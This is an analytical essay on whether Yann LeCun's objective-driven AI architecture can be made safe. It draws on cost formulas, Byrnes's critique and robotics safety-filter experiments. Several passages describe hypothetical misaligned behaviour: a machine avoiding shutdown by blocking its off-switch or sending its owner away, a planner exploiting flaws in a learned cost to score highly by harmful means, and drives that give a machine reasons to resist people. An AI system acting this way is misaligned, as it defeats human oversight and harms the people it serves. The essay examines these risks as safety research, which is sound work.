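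A planner can't look years ahead, so the system also has to estimate costs that arise after a plan ends. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two components for this. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and fixed, and measures immediate trouble, such as damage to the machine or a breach of a behavioural rule. The critic is a network that learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. So even in LeCun's original plan, the machine's behaviour depends partly on something it learns in training.

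Fine-tuning takes place before anyone uses a language model, and developers have to hope that it carries over to prompts they never tried. In LeCun's design, a guardrail instead applies to every plan the system considers when choosing what to do, and engineers can edit it without retraining everything else. It can also cover many routes to the same harm, because requests phrased in countless ways could all end with a knife next to a child, and the predicted states would look much alike. This is the best reason to think LeCun's design could improve on a language model.

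The kitchen robot now has two possible plans. Under plan A it waits for the child to move, which has a task cost of 1 and does no harm. Under plan B it swings its arm past the child, which has a task cost of only 0.2 but a true harm of 10. If the weight on harm is 5 and the predictions are accurate, the total cost is 1 for A and 0.2 + 5 × 10 = 50.2 for B, so the robot waits. But if the world model predicts a harm of only 0.1 for B, the total for B is 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the robot swings its arm, again choosing the plan with the lower total cost, as it was designed to do.

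A sufficiently important task can also outweigh the guardrail when every prediction is right. If every harmless plan had a task cost of 60, the system would choose plan B, with its total cost of 50.2. LeCun told TIME that such a system cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails, but a weighted sum allows such outputs. To rule them out, engineers would have to make the guardrail a hard limit and reject any plan whose predicted harm exceeds it. They would also need a safe fallback for when no plan passes. Stopping is usually safe for a kitchen robot but not for a lorry in the fast lane of a motorway.

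### Submission, empathy and kitchen knives

LeCun gave examples of guardrails in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI something like a mother's instinct to care for her baby. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, Hinton thought that trying to keep smarter machines permanently subservient would fail. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reported that his two main guardrails were submission to humans and empathy. He added that machines would need many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

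The knife rule is easy to write down. If the robot knows where people are, G could be the speed of its arm whenever somebody is within a metre. A programmer could test this with a dummy.

Empathy has no such measure. Distress and pleasure are unreliable guides to it, since a parent who takes a child for a vaccination causes distress out of kindness, and a flatterer can please someone without being kind. Submission to humans is somewhat clearer, but it doesn't specify whom a robot should obey if its owner and the owner's elderly mother give opposite orders. It also has to cover more than direct disobedience. Switching the robot off would stop it from finishing its task, so the search will favour plans in which that doesn't happen. An engineer can easily penalise blocking the switch, as LeCun said in 2019 about Russell's coffee robot. It is harder to penalise everything that has the same effect,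 such as sending the owner on an unnecessary errand.

LeCun compares his guardrails to instincts, which he says evolution has hard-wired into animals and people. He also notes that parental instincts extend to other species, so that people protect and befriend helpless animals they might otherwise eat. This shows that a built-in drive responds to cues, such as big eyes and a small body, and can be triggered by things unrelated to the reason it evolved. A guardrail that responded to outward signs of human welfare could likewise be triggered by things unrelated to people's actual welfare.

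The design had hardly changed by April 2026. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), his slides for a lecture at Brown University, again included boxes for guardrail objectives that "implement safety constraints", without specifying the constraints.

### Can anyone write the built-in cost?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, examined LeCun's design in 2023 and concluded that it depends on an unsolved technical problem. He argued that nobody knows what to put into the intrinsic cost so that a powerful machine would be kind or accept control.

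Byrnes began with the drives LeCun had suggested for the machine, including counterparts of hunger, pain and curiosity. Each gives the machine a reason to resist people. If it finds a low battery unpleasant, for instance, it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. Engineers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes thought the machine might need curiosity to learn at all. A harmless-sounding goal like designing a better solar cell also gives the machine a reason to resist, because it can't finish the design after somebody has switched it off.

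LeCun's paper also called for drives that would make the machine care about people, but it described them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes worked out how engineers might build one. They could show people video from the robot's cameras, ask them to score each scene for signs such as happiness in the people nearby, train a network to predict the scores, and install it permanently as part of the intrinsic cost. He then imagined a machine that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin so that they thank it all day. The network might score this very highly, since nobody would have put anything like it in the training data.

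The planner would also search for such cases, because it looks for whatever the cost network scores best, and a network's highest scores often come from strange inputs that its designers never considered. In Byrnes's milder example, a machine discovers that certain textures in a video produce an absurdly good score, so it makes such videos and watches them on a loop. The critic may also be wrong about unfamiliar plans, even if the intrinsic cost is right, because it only predicts that cost.

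One objection is that the cost network would read the world model's internal representation rather than raw video, so it might respond to a person's actual condition and not only to a smile. Byrnes replied that this could make the labelling harder, because people would have to judge numbers whose meaning they don't know. The representation may also change as the machine learns, so a pattern that once stood for a person in pain could come to stand for something else. The cost network, which nobody may alter, would still treat it as a person in pain. Engineers could freeze the world model between releases, but the machine would then learn little from its own experience.

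Byrnes leaves open that the problem can be solved. Most people care about others, so some mechanism in the brain must produce this, and he guesses that a description of the brain's innate drives would run to hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines. But he objects that nobody knows what those lines are, and that it makes no sense to treat them as a detail to fill in after building the rest of the machine.

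Ivan Vendrov drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same design in *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*. He expected that if LeCun's architecture prevailed, safety work would resemble that for self-driving cars. Engineers can understand and test each component separately, but the components interact with one another and with an endless variety of streets, so safety takes enormous and continuing investment in testing and backup systems.

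The comparison with cars fits the kitchen knife example better than it fits empathy. The worst things a car can do are mostly collisions, which engineers can define in metres and detect with sensors. Self-driving companies have found collisions hard to avoid, but they have not had to work out what counts as one. A general assistant that drafts laws or runs a company could do harm that no sensor would detect.

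*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a research survey, makes a related distinction between two kinds of failure. In a specification error, the hazard is missing from the costs. If the robot's guardrail covers people but not the family cat, plan B costs only 0.2 when the cat is in the way, however well the machine predicts what will happen. In cost underestimation, the hazard is in the costs but the machine predicts too little of it, as when it put the harm to the child at 0.1. The survey warns that correcting one failure, whether by adding the missing objective or by improving the world model, does not correct the other. Better predictions could even make a specification error worse, by helping the machine find more effective plans that happen to hurt the cat.

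### Predictions outside familiar territory

LeCun's 2024 slides list planning with inaccurate world models as an unsolved problem. Robotics researchers have since measured how serious it is. They usually build a safety filter, which checks each action a planner proposes and substitutes a safer one if it looks dangerous. A filter differs slightly from penalizing harm in the planner's objective, but both methods rely on a world model's predictions.

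Some harms, such as a robot spilling a drink, are too difficult to express as a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise failure from the world model's internal state, then used the world model's predictions to work out which actions would lead to failure. This method is close to what LeCun would need for any guardrail that engineers can't write by hand.

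Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) showed in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* how such a filter can fail. In a simple simulation, they trained a world model on drives that never entered a forbidden area. When they used it to predict a drive into that area, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe spot elsewhere, so the prediction contained no failure for the filter to detect.

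Seo and colleagues then tested a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without knocking off the top one. The world model had learned from 3,000 recordings, both good and bad. Over 1,000 random starting positions, the robot failed 41% of the time with no filter and 30% with an ordinary learned filter. They improved the filter by training several networks to predict the next state and treating strong disagreement among them as a danger in itself. Failures fell to 20%, though the robot ran out of time in another 8% of trials, up from 1%.

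A cruder measure of uncertainty, which didn't separate ignorance from ordinary randomness, made the system more cautious. It cut failures to 18% but left more trials unfinished, at 28%. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't rule out failures, and that a world model can also mispredict situations that look familiar.

The kitchen example has the same trade-off. If engineers suspect that the robot may underestimate harm as badly as it did for plan B, they can raise the weight on harm from 5 to anything above 8, and the robot will choose plan A again. But a higher weight also makes every false alarm count for more, and if the weight is high enough, the robot will stand in the kitchen and do nothing.

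### Hazards that perception leaves out

A machine can also go wrong before it makes any prediction, if its representation of the present omits a hazard. JEPA, LeCun's preferred kind of world model, is prone to this because it leaves out details that don't help it predict, and some of those details may matter a great deal for safety.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this with a JEPA world model of a type LeCun helped design. A planner pushed a ball through a simulated U-shaped maze containing a block that was plainly visible in the camera image. To test whether the safety filter could use this information, the researchers created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which was chosen so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

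They compared three ways of using examples labelled safe or dangerous. One trained a classifier on top of the finished world model. Another added the labels to the world model's training, and a third trained a separate perception network on the labels alone. They set every filter's threshold to let through about 2% of dangerous pushes.

| Where the safety labels went | Scene pairs judged correctly | Block collisions let through | Safe pushes refused |
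|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the finished world model | 0% | 15.3% | 30% |
| The world model's own training | 10% | 11.6% | 32% |
| A separate perception network | 86% | 2.9% | 16% |

The ordinary world model had discarded almost all information about the block, so its filter treated both scenes the same way in all 600 pairs. It rejected both pushes in 484 pairs and allowed both in 116. A better classifier wouldn't have helped, since a classifier can't recover information that isn't in its input. The filter still met its overall target, letting through 1.8% of all dangerous pushes, because most of the danger in the maze came from the walls. But it let through dangerous pushes involving the block nearly eight times as often as the target allows, a failure that an average error rate can hide.

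Poor perception made the system too cautious as well as unsafe. With the filter on the ordinary world model, the planner reached 39% of reachable goals, compared with 72% without a filter. With the separate network it also reached 72%, and collisions with the block fell from 11% of runs to 1%. Mootz and colleagues note that they tested only one maze and one world model. Still, the experiment shows the weakness of the simplest design. It also shows how engineers might repair that design once they know which hazard the system fails to detect, as the researchers did here because they had placed the block themselves.

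### Why search makes small errors worse

Even rare errors in a world model can matter when a planner compares many actions. V-JEPA 2, the robot system described earlier, compared 800 candidate actions in each round of its search. Suppose a world model badly underestimates the harm of 1 harmful plan in 1,000 and is right about the rest. If a planner considers 800 harmful shortcuts and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.999^800, or about 55%. With 8,000 shortcuts, it is 99.97%.

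The planner would then probably choose one of the misjudged plans, because a harmful shortcut that looks harmless has a lower total than a safe detour. In the kitchen example, it chooses plan B whenever that plan's predicted harm is below 0.16. A more thorough search is more likely to find a misjudged plan, so the machine may become more dangerous as its planning improves, even if its world model gets no worse.

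Real errors cluster, so the exact percentages mean little. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* reports some support for the general effect in research on planning with learned costs, but cautions against blaming the world model for every resulting failure. The effect matters for the comparison with language models because an ordinary chatbot gives its worst answers when somebody stumbles on an unusual prompt or searches for one, while an objective-driven machine would carry out that kind of search itself as part of its normal operation.

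### A robot that parks without crashing

The closest test of LeCun's design so far is *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, November 2026), which used LeWorldModel, which LeCun co-wrote, to park simulated vehicles from overhead images. There were 96 parking tasks each for a car, a tractor with a trailer, and a car in a realistic reconstruction of an actual car park. A run counted as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or jackknifed.

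One version worked much like the formula above. A network learned to use the world model's predicted states to predict the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the planner heavily penalized any plan in which the predicted distance was negative. In two of the three settings, this version was unsafe in more than a third of the runs.

The full version changed several things at once. It converted the predictions into positions and angles, and mapped the obstacles from the current image. It also widened the predicted path by a margin for error, which the researchers had set using 1,000 recordings held out from training. The planner then kept an action only if the whole widened path stayed clear and the vehicle could still brake to a safe stop. Every plan therefore had to meet the safety condition, however low its task cost.

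| Setting | Learned safety penalty: parked | Unsafe | Full system: parked | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29.2% | 36.5% | 84.4% | 0% |
| Tractor and trailer | 35.4% | 41.7% | 82.3% | 0% |
| Car in a realistic car park | 57.3% | 12.5% | 99.0% | 0% |

This result supports LeCun's position. The safe version also parked far more often, so the usual tradeoff between safety and usefulness didn't apply here. When the researchers removed the margin for error but kept the checks, some unsafe runs returned and fewer vehicles parked, which suggests that allowing for bad predictions helped with both safety and parking.

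With no unsafe runs in 288, the true rate of unsafe runs could still be as high as about 1%. Kim and colleagues also proved that a vehicle that follows its plan to the end has at least a 95% chance of obeying the limits at the checkpoints along the way, which is a narrower guarantee than "safe by construction" suggests. The proof assumes that the new situation resembles the recordings used to set the margin, that obstacles stay still and that the system doesn't underestimate them. It also doesn't cover making a new plan every fifth of a second, as the vehicle did in the tests. If each of 100 separate plans had only a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them were safe would be about 0.6%. The vehicle did much better than this in the tests, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

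The success also depended on defining harm in metres and degrees. The researchers could translate the world model's predictions into a trailer's position because everyone agrees on what that position is. To do the same for empathy, they would need to know which physical facts to measure.

Predictions do not reliably help language-model agents either. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gave such agents forecasts of what their actions would do. Relying more heavily on the forecasts did not steadily improve safety. Using the forecasts to restrict actions protected some agents in some environments, but it could also stop agents from finishing their tasks, and it took considerably more computing.

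### Does the long tail come back?

LeCun rejects fine-tuning because developers can't train a model on every prompt. If a guardrail network has to learn what harm is from examples, engineers can't train it on every situation either. A plan may get a low harm score only because no labelled example resembled it.

LeCun lists "learning cost modules" among the open problems in his slides, so he accepts that at least some costs would have to be learned. He suggests giving a low cost to behaviour that the system has observed. But on an earlier slide he criticises language models for mimicking the behaviour in their training data. A cost learned from what people do would also reflect their carelessness and prejudice unless someone chose the examples well, as developers try to do when they fine-tune a language model.

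Engineers could let users add guardrails later. *AnySafe* (2025) introduced a filter that can take a new constraint while the robot is running, given as an example image of what to avoid. The filter then treats any state similar enough to the image as a failure. This is much more convenient than retraining, and it fits LeCun's claim that people will be able to correct these machines. But the filter measures similarity using the world model's learned representation, and Mootz and colleagues found that a clear path and a blocked one can be nearly identical in such a representation.

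Hand-written rules avoid this problem. A limit on the speed of a robot's arm or the size of a payment holds even in situations nobody foresaw, as long as the machine measures the speed or amount correctly. But engineers can build the same limits into the software that carries out a language model's instructions. The clearest guarantee in LeCun's design therefore covers only cases where a language model could have the same guarantee.

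Objective-driven AI would still have one advantage over a language model constrained by rules, because it could check a plan's consequences. A rule around a language model usually checks only the next command, such as an instruction to delete a folder, and can't determine whether the folder holds the only copy of the customer records. A planner with a good world model could predict that the records would be lost and reject the plan for that reason. How much safer this makes the machine depends on how often its predictions are right in unfamiliar cases. The robot experiments above involved blocks, balls and parked cars, so they are weak evidence that a planner would correctly predict what happens to a company's records.

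### LeCun's best reply

LeCun could accept nearly all of this and call it unfinished engineering work, since he already expects the guardrails to need correcting. That claim is weaker than "safe by construction" suggests, but much easier to defend.

LeCun could add that his design makes mistakes easier to locate. After an accident, engineers could check whether perception missed the child, the world model misjudged the arm or the guardrail left out knives, and repair that part. A language model mixes all these functions in the same parameters. Even Byrnes thinks it matters that such a machine has a separate world model and value estimate, and that engineers know where each one is. The maze experiment is a small example of this kind of repair. The researchers traced the fault to perception, added a separate network and removed most of the collisions.

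His turbojet comparison, which implies that it is too early to ask about safety, is less convincing. In a version that Taylor (2023) reported, LeCun imagined someone asking about the engine's safety in 1930, before anyone had invented it. But the British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930, so anyone who saw his drawings could already have asked what would happen if a turbine blade broke. Likewise, LeCun published his own design in 2022, and people can see that a planner will exploit errors in its cost function before anyone has finished building the machine.

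The most promising answer to bad predictions is for the machine to estimate how reliable its predictions are. LeCun said in his conversation with Manyika that future AI systems should be able to do this. He adds in his slides that a system can plan for the worst case instead of the average one. If the kitchen robot estimates that plan B will cause harm between 0.1 and 10, and plans for the worst, B costs 50.2 again and the robot waits. A version of this idea worked in both the block-plucking and parking experiments.

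LeCun, however, brought up this ability when describing curiosity. He said that when the outcome of an action is uncertain, the machine should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. A baby in a high chair learns about gravity this way, by throwing toys on the floor. But a robot holding a knife should avoid actions whose outcomes are uncertain, and so should an agent that could delete a hospital's records. Engineers could confine such experiments to a simulator or a sandbox, but the machine would then learn only about the hazards that somebody had thought to include.

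Worst-case planning also helps only with harms that the costs include. Even if the robot assumed the worst outcome for the cat, plan B would still have a cost of 0.2, because harm to the cat isn't included in the costs.
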